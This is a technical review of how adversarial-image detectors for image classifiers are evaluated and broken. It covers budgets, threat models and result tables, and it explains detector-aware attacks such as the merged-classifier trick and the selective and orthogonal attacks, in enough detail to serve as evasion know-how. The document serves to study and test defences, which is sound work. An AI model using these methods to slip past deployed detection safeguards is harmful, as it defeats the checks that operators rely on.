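To reproduce an attack, a reader needs its name, norm, budget, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and whether it is targeted. The reader also needs the confidence setting for CW and the number of queries for query-only attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that targeted attacks usually need larger changes than untargeted ones.

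The meaning of ε also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had preprocessed the images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their ε is not a tenth of the brightness range. *GraphRectify* converts its budget and step size to match the normalised images, so 8/255 still refers to the original pixel values.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
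|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | No fixed standard; 0.3 on MNIST |
| L2 budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | No fixed standard |
| PGD step size | 2/255 | Usually as for CIFAR-10 | 0.01 on MNIST |
| PGD steps | 7 to 20 | Usually as for CIFAR-10 | 40 to 100 on MNIST |

The step sizes and step counts for CIFAR-10 and MNIST come from Mądry and colleagues. Other papers stay close to the CIFAR-10 values. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses an L-infinity budget of 0.032 (8/255 rounded up), an L2 budget of 0.5, and 7 steps, each a fifth of the budget. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), which is roughly a quarter larger than the standard one.

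A perturbation budget of 0.3, carried over from MNIST, is very large for Fashion-MNIST. It lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 76 out of 255. MNIST digits stay readable because they are almost purely black and white, but clothes come in many shades of grey, and the same budget could erase the shading that separates a shirt from a coat. Mądry and colleagues point out that at any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

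A reader can also check whether an attack had enough steps to use its full budget. Ten steps of 0.5/255 change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts from the clean image cannot reach a budget of 8/255.

### "White-box" often refers to the classifier only

In detector papers, a "white-box" attacker often knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector, whereas in security research the term generally means an attacker who knows the whole system. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, define white-box attacks by access to the classifier's architecture, weights and training data, and separately assume that the attacker has "zero-knowledge" of the detector. The main results in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also come from attacks that have white-box access to the image classifier but don't try to avoid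 the detector.

The attacks in a table headed "white-box" may all be detector-unaware. Such attacks are not designed to evade the detector, so they do so only by chance. Attacks that target the classifier and detector together usually lower the detection rate, often substantially.

"Gray-box" also describes what the attacker knows about the classifier. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier's training data but not its architecture, and creates the adversarial images on a surrogate model.

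### Eight detectors on the same images

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors under these assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a small convolutional network with 89.11% accuracy on clean images. They attacked it with 18 white-box settings, covering FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. They also used four black-box attacks: Square, HopSkipJump, one that shifts and rotates the image, and one that alters individual pixels. For the gray-box test, they ran 17 of the white-box settings on a surrogate that differed from the real classifier by one layer. All the attacks were untargeted, and the detection rates count only images that fooled the classifier.

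| Detector | What it measures | FPR | White-box | Black-box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Density of features and uncertainty of predictions | 3.9% | 46.3% | 33.5% | 26.0% |
| LID | Spread of an image's nearest neighbours | 10.0% | 67.1% | 88.8% | 30.4% |
| NSS | Local contrast statistics of the pixels | 6.6% | 47.9% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after simplifying the image | 5.1% | 43.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
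| MagNet | Error when an autoencoder rebuilds the image | 0.8% | 10.1% | 24.5% | 13.8% |
| DNR | Confidence of classifiers reading inner layers | 10.0% | 27.2% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| SFAD | Confidence, uncertainty and disagreement between classifiers | 10.9% | 51.7% | 93.0% | 65.5% |
| NIC | Activations in each layer | 10.1% | 78.7% | 58.2% | Not tested |

The last three columns show average detection rates on CIFAR-10, and the false-positive rates (FPRs) come from the white-box tests. NIC has the highest white-box average, but Aldahdooh and colleagues did not test it on surrogate attacks because it takes so much computation. SFAD, their own detector, has the highest average in each of the other two columns.

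The table doesn't show which detector is best, because the detectors' false-positive rates range from 0.77% to 10.9%. MagNet's threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean images but flagged only 0.77%, so a lower threshold would have raised its detection rate by an unknown amount. LID has no fixed false-positive rate, because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a new version for each white-box attack. Against one L1 version of PGD, LID caught 69% of the attacked images but flagged 21% of the clean ones. Against a weaker L1 version, it flagged no images, attacked or clean.

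The averages also depend on the choice of attacks. PGD accounts for eight of the 18 white-box settings, so a detector that is weak against PGD gets a low average even if it does well against other attacks. SFAD caught 95.0% of the JSMA examples and 89.6% of the DeepFool examples, but only 10.95% of the PGD examples with an L2 budget of 0.5, the standard budget for CIFAR-10. It flagged almost exactly the same share of clean images, so at that threshold it did no better than flagging images at random.

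Individual attacks explain much more than the averages do:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | MagNet | Feature squeezing | LID | NSS | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 16 | 3.1% | 35.3% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| FGSM, budget 32 | 100.0% | 32.8% | 94.2% | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| PGD, L1 budget 5 | 0.4% | 75.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 66.1% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8 | 0.6% | 8.2% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
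| PGD, L-infinity budget 16 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8, made on the surrogate | 0.4% | 46.4% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 26.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.6% | 84.2% | 88.3% | 21.4% | 95.6% |

### Why MagNet goes from 3% to 100%

MagNet flags images that its autoencoders reconstruct poorly. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that on CIFAR-10 it detects large alterations more easily than small ones, because small ones produce reconstruction errors similar to those of clean images.

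The jump is probably so abrupt because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly the budget, which adds almost the same amount of noise to every image. The images' reconstruction errors should then be close together, so a budget large enough to push one image over the threshold should push nearly all of them over it. MagNet's results on other attacks are consistent with this explanation. It caught 94% of the Square examples, which had budgets of at least 32, but only 0.6% of the HopSkipJump examples.

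An attacker has no reason to use the budget at which MagNet succeeds. FGSM with a budget of 8 already reduces the classifier's accuracy to 14.45%, and a budget of 32 reduces it only to 11.25%. PGD with a budget of 8 reduces accuracy to 0.78%, and MagNet detects fewer than 1% of the images from that attack.

MagNet's results also show that an attack's name doesn't always indicate how large its changes are. MagNet flagged 57% of the DeepFool examples, although DeepFool is meant to find small changes. Many of these images must have contained fairly large changes, perhaps because of how the software implemented the attack.

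### Why feature squeezing misses the stronger attack

For feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues reduced each colour to 32 levels and smoothed the images in two ways. The weak L1 version of PGD left the classifier with 43% accuracy, so many of the images that fooled it were probably barely across the decision boundary. A little smoothing can move such an image back to its correct class, which changes the prediction sharply and causes the detector to flag the image.

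PGD with an L-infinity budget of 16 moves the image much further into the wrong class. With 32 colour levels, neighbouring levels are about 8 units apart, so a change of 16 remains after rounding as a shift of about two levels. The classifier gives the same wrong label with similar confidence before and after rounding, so the detector measures very little change. Feature squeezing flagged 0.2% of these images but 5.07% of clean ones, so by its measure the attacked images looked more normal than the clean ones.

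Results from surrogate attacks support this explanation. Feature squeezing detected 46% of the adversarial images when PGD with a budget of 8 attacked the surrogate, and 8% when it attacked the real classifier. An image deep inside the wrong class for the surrogate may be nearer the real classifier's decision boundary, where smoothing can change its label.

High confidence also helps attacks against SFAD, which relies partly on confidence. SFAD caught 88% of CW examples at zero confidence, but for a high-confidence version of the attack it caught 58% at a budget of 8 and 34% at a budget of 16. HopSkipJump stops near the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and SFAD caught 96% of its examples. A paper that tests only attacks that stop early will therefore tend to overstate how well detectors like SFAD do against PGD.

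### Why LID fails on images from a surrogate

LID flagged 94.4% of the images that PGD generated directly on the classifier with a budget of 8, but only 2.8% of those that the same attack generated on the surrogate. It flagged 1.8% of clean images, so it barely distinguished the surrogate images from clean ones.

LID's training may help explain this failure. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it on attacked images, clean images, and images with random noise of about the same size as the attack, which they labelled as clean. The attacked images all came from PGD on the real classifier, which pushes that network's inner features to extreme and distinctive positions. An attack on a surrogate follows a different gradient. It can still change the real classifier's label, but its effect on the inner features may be closer to that of random noise, which LID was trained to classify as clean.

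The other results are consistent with this. The detection rate for BIM, which also follows the classifier's gradient over many steps, falls from 88% to 4%. The rate for FGSM with a budget of 8, which takes only one step, barely changes, from 53% to 49%. NSS uses only the pixels, not the classifier, and its detection rate for PGD falls only from 57% to 51%. KD+BU uses the classifier's features, and its rate drops from 92% to 2%. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this drop to transferred images lying in dense regions and having low uncertainty, as clean images do.

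Attacks computed on a surrogate model usually fool the classifier less often than attacks computed on the classifier itself. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against 7-step PGD computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy trained only on clean images. Without any attack, its accuracy was 87.3%.

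An attacker facing LID could still do better with the surrogate. PGD on the real classifier fools it on about 99% of the images it would otherwise get right, but LID misses only 5.6% of the resulting adversarial images, so the attack beats both the classifier and LID between 5% and 6% of the time. A surrogate attack that gets past LID 97.2% of the time would match that rate if it fooled the classifier on just 6% of images. An attacker who knows less about the classifier may therefore be more dangerous, and a test that covers only white-box attacks would not reveal this.

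### Training on PGD and testing on other attacks

A detector can do well on one attack it was not trained on and badly on another. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained NSS only on PGD examples, and on CIFAR-10 it caught nearly all FGSM examples with a budget of 16 but only 1.5% of Square examples. PGD and FGSM both spread fine noise across the whole image, while Square changes the colour of whole patches, which probably affects local contrast differently.

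*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports better results with a 2026 method. The detector uses a vision-language model to measure how well each image matches 70 general descriptions, covering categories such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the matches in 43 numbers. Some of these numbers describe how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small network turns the 43 numbers into a suspicion score.

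In one test, the detector was trained only on PGD examples and then evaluated on four other attacks: MI-FGSM, Flow, CW and AutoAttack. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack that adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. Flow bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. CW used a confidence setting of 10. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for two of the three image networks tested, along with the AUC from using the model's highest class probability as the score.

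| Network and attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only | Class probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CW | 99.59% | 90.35% | 70.39% |
| ViT-B/16, MI-FGSM | 98.58% | 95.07% | 92.59% |
| ViT-B/16, Flow | 99.91% | 96.60% | 94.04% |
| ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | 99.01% | 97.84% | 94.37% |
| ConvNeXt, CW | 99.95% | 96.90% | 73.02% |
| ConvNeXt, MI-FGSM | 98.53% | 92.39% | 93.79% |
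| ConvNeXt, Flow | 99.93% | 92.06% | 95.83% |
| ConvNeXt, AutoAttack | 98.86% | 97.81% | 94.88% |

The detector clearly learned something that carries over to other attacks, as its AUC on unseen attacks was at least 90% across all three networks and all three image sets in the paper. Still, the drop in AUC makes the loss look smaller than it is. For CW on ViT-B/16, the chance that a clean image outscores an attacked one rises more than twentyfold, from 0.4% to almost 10%.

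Of the four attacks, AutoAttack is the easiest for the PGD-trained detector to catch, and it is also the most similar to PGD. Its first component is a version of PGD, which probably fools an ordinary classifier on nearly every image, leaving few for the other components to attack. CW and Flow are stronger tests of whether a detector can handle unfamiliar attacks.

The results for MI-FGSM and Flow are less impressive when compared with the last column. On ConvNeXt, the class probability alone beats the PGD-trained detector on both attacks, although it needs no attacked images for training. The trained detector is far ahead in every case only on CW. A paper that reports transfer to new attacks without such a baseline can make success on an easy attack look like generalisation.

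### Moving a detector to another classifier

Replacing a classifier also causes problems for detectors that use its internal features, because two networks can give the same labels but represent images differently. *GraphRectify* measures how this replacement affects a detector and proposes a way to adapt the detector.

The detector in *GraphRectify* takes features from four stages of the classifier and learns how they relate to each other in clean and attacked images. The experiments transfer it from ResNet18 to ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, which has a different design. For each transfer, *GraphRectify* keeps the detector's main part fixed and trains only the layers that convert the new classifier's features into inputs for it. These layers also use the old classifier's features for the same image as a reference.

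The table gives the average AUC on CIFAR-10 across the three moves and four attacks. It compares the adapted detector with one trained from scratch on the new classifier, using the same images.

| Share of training images | Trained from scratch | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| 25% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

Without adaptation, the average AUC was 33.6%, well below the 50% of random guessing. *GraphRectify* attributes such results to a mismatch between the features of the two networks. The attacks probably contributed too, because all four were detector-aware and tried to lower the suspicion score, which can push the AUC below 50% even if the detector's scores are otherwise meaningless. For the move to MobileNetV2, some translation layers also had random starting values, so that case is not a pure test of reusing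 a trained detector.

With 1% of the training images, about 420, the detector trained from scratch did better than the adapted one. The adapted detector was ahead from 5% onwards, although its 2.3-point lead at 5% is smaller than the variation between its three training runs. Neither method improved with more than 25% of the images. One likely reason is that each run used at most 12,800 images in total, less than a third of the 42,000 available.

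*GraphRectify* trained its adapted detector on PGD examples. Across three image sets, the detector's average AUC was 87.4% against PGD, 91.2% against an attack modelled on Auto-PGD and 88.5% against one modelled on CW. AUC was lowest against FGSM, the simplest of the four attacks, at 83.6%, so an attack that is weak against the classifier is not necessarily easy to detect.

The adapted detector still needs the old classifier to process every image and supply the reference features, so the old classifier has to stay in the system even after a new one replaces it.

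## Testing against an attacker who knows about the detector

In the eight-detector comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, no attacker tried to get past the detector. A detector that fails such a test needs no further testing, but one that passes may still fail as soon as someone targets it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker by what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
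- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training images.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, with all their weights, and can compute gradients through both.

Zero-knowledge attacks are detector-unaware. Limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers can both build detector-aware attacks, but a limited-knowledge attacker has to build them using a substitute for the real detector.

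### Why a security claim needs a fully informed attacker

Calling a detector secure is a claim about every change within the budget, including changes nobody has tried. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compare such a claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof, because the researcher has to show that no attacker can succeed. Nobody can test every attacker, so the best available substitute is an attacker with perfect knowledge, who can do everything a less informed one can. That includes ignoring the detector or preparing images on a surrogate, which worked well against LID, so a full-knowledge test should include these simpler attacks too.

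Secrecy is also hard to rely on. Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key, which is random and easy to replace after a leak. A detector's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, but replacing them requires retraining the detector, and the new weights help only if attacks on the old ones don't work on them.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

Defenders can argue that real attackers rarely have the weights of the system they attack. A company may run its detector on its own servers, where an outsider sees at most whether an image passed. Carlini and Wagner tested whether attacks can succeed without those weights. For several detectors, they trained two models in the same way on separate halves of the training data, attacked one with full access, and tried the resulting images on the other.

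On MNIST, keeping the weights secret gave little protection. One detector adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. Attacks on it worked 98% of the time on the unseen model and needed changes only 4% larger than attacks on an unseen model without a detector. Another detector takes its input from the classifier's inner layers. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, 84% of the attack images evaded detection, and 98% did with changes 28% larger. Against a detector based on feature density, an attacker with a twentieth of the training images, none of which the defender had used, did as well as one with full access.

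Limited knowledge hinders an attacker more on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that an image had to change about four times as much to fool an unseen CIFAR-10 model as to fool a known one. Their changes to an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's images had an average L2 length of 0.169. Four times that is about 0.68, which exceeds RobustBench's limit of 0.5. Secrecy could therefore stop many of these attacks under a strict limit. However, Carlini and Wagner set no fixed limit and considered even larger changes on CIFAR-10 imperceptible.

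*RAID* (2025) studies a related problem, detecting AI-generated images. It tests attacks made against each of seven detectors on the other six. Their success depends largely on whether the two detectors have similar architectures. Among detectors built on CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, the lowest success rate was 77.6%. The attacks had budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, well above the CIFAR standard, so the exact rate may not apply to smaller changes.

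The defender's reply is therefore partly right. An attacker without full knowledge needs to make larger changes or guess the architecture well. But the defender can't measure how well a future attacker will guess, and many systems use the same few public architectures. A partial-knowledge result is therefore useful alongside a full-knowledge result but is a poor substitute for one.

### Ten detectors in 2017

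Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the original researchers had not released their code. All their attacks were targeted. They mainly measured how much the attacker had to change the image, and counted a detector as useful if it forced a larger change. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for eight of the ten detectors.

| What the detector uses | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
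|---|---|---|
| A second network reading the pixels (two detectors) | 70% flagged at 40% FPR | Succeeds with under 5% more distortion |
| A second network reading inner layers | 81% flagged at 28% FPR | Succeeds with 34% more distortion |
| Principal components of the pixels | No detectable difference | Not needed |
| Principal components of inner layers | 56% flagged at 40% FPR by its first stage | Not needed |
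| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | No difference found, even with 10,000 images | Not needed |
| Density of features | Attacked image looks more normal than the original in 80% of cases | Not needed |
| Uncertainty under dropout | 95% flagged | Succeeds 98% of the time with about five times the distortion |

The other two change the image before classifying it. The first keeps only the image's principal components, and Carlini and Wagner found it easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. The second blurs the image by averaging each three-by-three block of pixels. Blurring undoes many attacks that don't account for it, but an attacker who expects it can treat it as one more layer of the network and doesn't need to change the image any more than without it.

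Most of these detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The detector that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA in its original test, but those attacks were too weak to show the problem. Against the CW attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

To attack this detector directly, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. They added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten CIFAR classes and gave it the score

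(D + 1) × (highest score among the ten classes)

where D is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If "frog" leads with a score of 10 and D is 0.5, the eleventh class gets 15 and wins. If D is −0.5, it gets 5 and "frog" wins. An image that this merged classifier labels "frog" therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the attacker can search for one with an ordinary attack. The average change grew from 0.169 to 0.227, still less than half of today's standard L2 budget.

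The same method at first failed against dropout uncertainty. This detector runs the image through the network many times (30 in these tests), each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples after an attack with the merged classifier. It computes its uncertainty from class probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting of the attack balanced the two goals.

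Carlini and Wagner then fixed a number of randomly thinned copies of the network and searched for an image that every copy would label with the target class, instead of trying to lower the uncertainty directly. If all the copies agree, the uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt could have reported in good faith that the detector caught 60% of attacks from a perfect-knowledge attacker.

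Dropout uncertainty is the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. The changes that fooled it on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 length of 1.1, more than twice the standard budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner judged these changes imperceptible, but a test limited to the standard budget would have ruled out many of them. The detector is strong partly because the attacker must find changes that work on many networks at once, which is nearly as hard as attacking an unseen network.

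### Adding two goals with a fixed weight

After 2017, researchers who tested detectors directly often combined the attacker's two goals into one sum and had the search minimise it:

classifier loss + λ × detector score

In this sum, the classifier loss falls as the classifier gets closer to giving the image the target label, and λ sets the weight of the detector term. The sum is easy to compute, but the image that minimizes it may not be a successful attack.

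Suppose the attacker wants the label "frog", λ is 1, and the detector accepts any image that scores below 0. Image A has a classifier loss of 3, so it still gets its correct label, and a detector score of −5. Image B has a loss of 0.5, which is low enough for the label "frog", and a detector score of −0.1. Only B is a successful attack, but A has the lower sum of loss and score (−2 against 0.4), so the search selects A. The researcher then records a failed attack and wrongly credits the detector.

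Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The search uses up its budget making the image look more benign after the detector has already accepted it. With a λ of 0.2, the search would have chosen B, but the right value differs between images and isn't known in advance. It can also change during a single search, and then no fixed value works.

Two attacks try to fool both the classifier and the detector. The selective attack works on one goal at a time. It changes the image until the classifier gives the target label, then lowers the detector score, and returns to the first goal if the label is lost. The orthogonal attack also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. This matters when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step would otherwise undo the one before.

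Bryniarski and colleagues tried these attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken before. The table gives the targeted success rate of the better of the two attacks in each case. The budget of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, a third of the standard budget for CIFAR.

| Detector | Image set | Original papers, 0.01 | Re-test at 5% FPR, 0.01 | Re-test at 5% FPR, 8/255 | Re-test at 50% FPR, 8/255 |
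|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The honeypot detector adds weaknesses to the classifier during training so that attacks will move towards them and leave a recognisable trace in the classifier's internal features. It had an AUC of 99.4% against FGSM. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. Sensitivity Inconsistency compares the classifier with a second one that is given a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector uses differences between neighbouring pixels.

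Even with thresholds low enough that these detectors flagged half of all clean images, between 62% and 98% of attacks at 8/255 succeeded. The researchers who designed the honeypot detector and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the new adversarial examples got past their systems. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network. It mainly shows that the pixel features are not a reliable sign of an attack.

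Neither new attack is always better. The selective attack succeeded 83% of the time against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, compared with 37% for the orthogonal attack, so a researcher who ran only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated the detector's strength. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly and expect each new detector to need an attack adapted to its design.

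Some adaptive attacks still use fixed weights. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares a set of images with a set of clean ones. Its adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with equal weight on both. A low success rate in such a test could mean that the detector is strong or that the attack searches inefficiently. Other papers, such as *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, still run the detector-aware attack as a separate experiment, in addition to their main results.

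### Checking that the attack was strong enough

When an attack fails, either the detector is strong or the attack is weak. A few inexpensive checks can expose a weak attack:

- A larger budget should never lower the success rate, because it permits every change that the smaller one did.
- With no limit on the change, almost every attack should succeed. The attacker could replace a picture of a cat with an untouched photograph of a truck, which the classifier will label "truck" and the detector will usually pass.
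- An attack that follows gradients should do much better than trying random changes.
- More steps or restarts should make little difference by the end.

It also helps to report how often the attack fooled the classifier and to confirm that every image stayed within the perturbation budget, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do. All these checks can reveal signs of a weak attack, but an attack can pass them and still be too weak.

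Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a test with a known answer. They modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then run the researcher's own attack to see if it finds one. For each clean image, the test has these steps:

1. Draw random altered images, some well inside the permitted budget and some at its edge. Keep only edge images that the detector passes.
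2. Keep the classifier's inner layers and replace its last layer with a new one that separates the inner images from the edge images without a single mistake. Every edge image is now an adversarial example for the clean one.
3. Run the attack on the modified classifier together with the unchanged detector, and record whether it finds a wrongly labelled image that the detector passes.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes to make sure the planted examples are not too easy to find.

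An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test, because the detector was not designed for the modified classifier and may flag very little. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test. They plant only examples that the detector flags, and the attack must find an image that is both wrongly labelled and flagged. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to fail one of the two versions.

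Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test of attacks to 13 published defences, three of which were detectors. In 11 cases, the attack from the original paper failed the test. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, but the attack used to measure it scored only 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. The researchers wrote a new attack that also made the image's inner features resemble those of a clean image from another class. This attack scored 99% on the test and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

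In another case the attack scored only 4% because a programming error let part of the network keep changing while the attack ran. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one of them because the researchers had run a sound attack with the wrong labels. An attack can also be useful without passing. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues broke the honeypot detector but doesn't pass the test, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that an even stronger attack exists. The test is most useful when a detector appears to withstand an attack, because a weak attack would then mislead people.

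### The verifier of November 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their own detector with detector-aware attacks from the start. The detector, which they call a verifier, begins as a copy of the classifier. The classifier chooses a label for each image, and the verifier computes its own probability for that label. The suspicion score is one minus this probability. If the classifier labels an image "frog" and the verifier assigns that label a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97.

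Each training update of the verifier starts with a seven-step PGD search, within 8/255, for an image that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label and that the verifier no longer labels correctly. The verifier then learns to give that image its correct label. It is in effect an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector, and such training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The verifier labels 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. Users still get their labels from the original classifier, so they don't lose this accuracy directly.

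The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs. Every attack targets the detector in its row.

| Detector | Attack | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | PGD, L-infinity | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Verifier | Auto-PGD, L-infinity | 79.1% | 38.6% | 57.5% |
| Verifier | AutoAttack followed by PGD, L-infinity | 79.2% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Verifier | CW-style, L2 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
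| Highest class probability | L-infinity | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | L-infinity | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Activation classifier | L-infinity | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | L-infinity | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The four standard scores give almost no protection. Energy measures confidence using all the class scores, not just the highest. The activation classifier is a simple model that takes the network's inner features as input. Results for the Mahalanobis distance show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Lorenz and colleagues found AUCs above 80% for two detectors of this type when PGD did not target them, while the AUC of a simplified version tested here drops to 0.6% under direct attack. The versions and classifiers differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

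With an AUC as low as 0.6%, a defender could reverse the rule and flag images that look too normal, but this would work only until the attacker learned of the change. The attacker could then stop lowering the score once it matched that of an ordinary clean image.

The verifier is much better than these four but still weak, since more than half of the successful L-infinity attacks get past it. The three L-infinity rows are almost identical, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far take as a sign that the verifier has learned something common to different attacks. The evidence for this is limited, because all three attacks rely on PGD or a version of it, and the verifier was trained on PGD. They report no results for the selective or orthogonal attacks, and a better attack could only raise the bypass rate.

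The L2 attack had a bypass rate of 95.6%, but it allowed changes with an L2 norm of up to 3.0, six times the RobustBench standard. The changes used to train the verifier had an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so the attacker could make larger changes than any used to train the verifier. The larger limit may explain much of the failure.

Results on STL-10, whose photographs measure 96 by 96 pixels, support this explanation. Changing every value in an image of that size by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight, and the bypass rate was only 37.6%. On SVHN, a set of house numbers with images as small as those in CIFAR-10, the rate was 94.5%. The verifier could do considerably better at the standard L2 budget than it did in the test that produced the 95.6% figure, but the attack still shows that training within one budget doesn't protect against a larger change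 in another norm.

The verifier's advantage comes almost entirely from training on detector-aware attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training lowered the AUC under PGD from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, leaving the verifier no better than the standard scores.

Signatures, which give the paper its title, contributed less. These are patterns of activation typical of clean images in the target class, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also steer the attacked images towards them during training. Without signatures, the AUC under PGD rose to 83.2% and the bypass rate fell to 51.1%. Signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

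### Other detectors trained or tested against direct attacks

In an earlier paper, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) reported far better results for detectors trained on attacks against themselves. They used six standard network designs as detectors and first trained them on ordinary PGD images. On CIFAR-10, these detectors had a perfect average AUC against PGD but an AUC of only 0.13 against the orthogonal attack. After further training on orthogonal attacks, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.98 against them, and the attacks' success rate at 5% FPR fell from 84% to 1%.

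These figures are hard to compare with the verifier's 79%, though they look much stronger. Lapid and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They tested with the attack they had trained on and a closely related one, the selective attack. All changes were measured in L-infinity.

In their results, the attacks also succeeded less often as the budget grew. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the orthogonal attack's success rate reached 17% at some budgets, but at 16/255 it was never above 5% for any of the six detectors. An attacker allowed 16/255 can still make a smaller change, so an attack that used its budget well would succeed at least as often when the budget grew. The low success rates at 16/255 therefore understate the danger, probably because the attack kept making large changes of the kind that the detectors had learned to recognise.

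Lapid and colleagues also found that, after the new training, the attacker's loss levelled off at a high value after a few steps. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the loss would behave the same way if the attacker's search had got stuck for a technical reason. The planted-example test could help tell which explanation is correct.

One of their untrained detectors makes the second possibility more plausible. Before the special training, the detector built on VGG-16 had an AUC of 0.61 against the orthogonal attack on CIFAR-10, even though nothing had been done to protect it, while the other five had AUCs between 0.00 and 0.15. The VGG-16 classifier also kept 6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, while all the others fell below 0.4%. Gradient attacks seem to work less well on this network for reasons largely unrelated to security.

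It is similarly unclear why the adapted detector in *GraphRectify* kept an average AUC of 87.4% under detector-aware PGD. Its training images came from attacks on the classifier alone, and the verifier fell to 1.0% without detector-aware training. Comparing features from several layers might make a detector naturally harder to evade, or the attack might have had trouble following gradients through the more complicated design. Until somebody checks the attack's strength, the fully trained verifier's lower score is better evidence of real resistance than the other two detectors' higher scores, because the attack defeated the verifier almost completely when detector-aware training was removed.

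### Can AI agents build these attacks?

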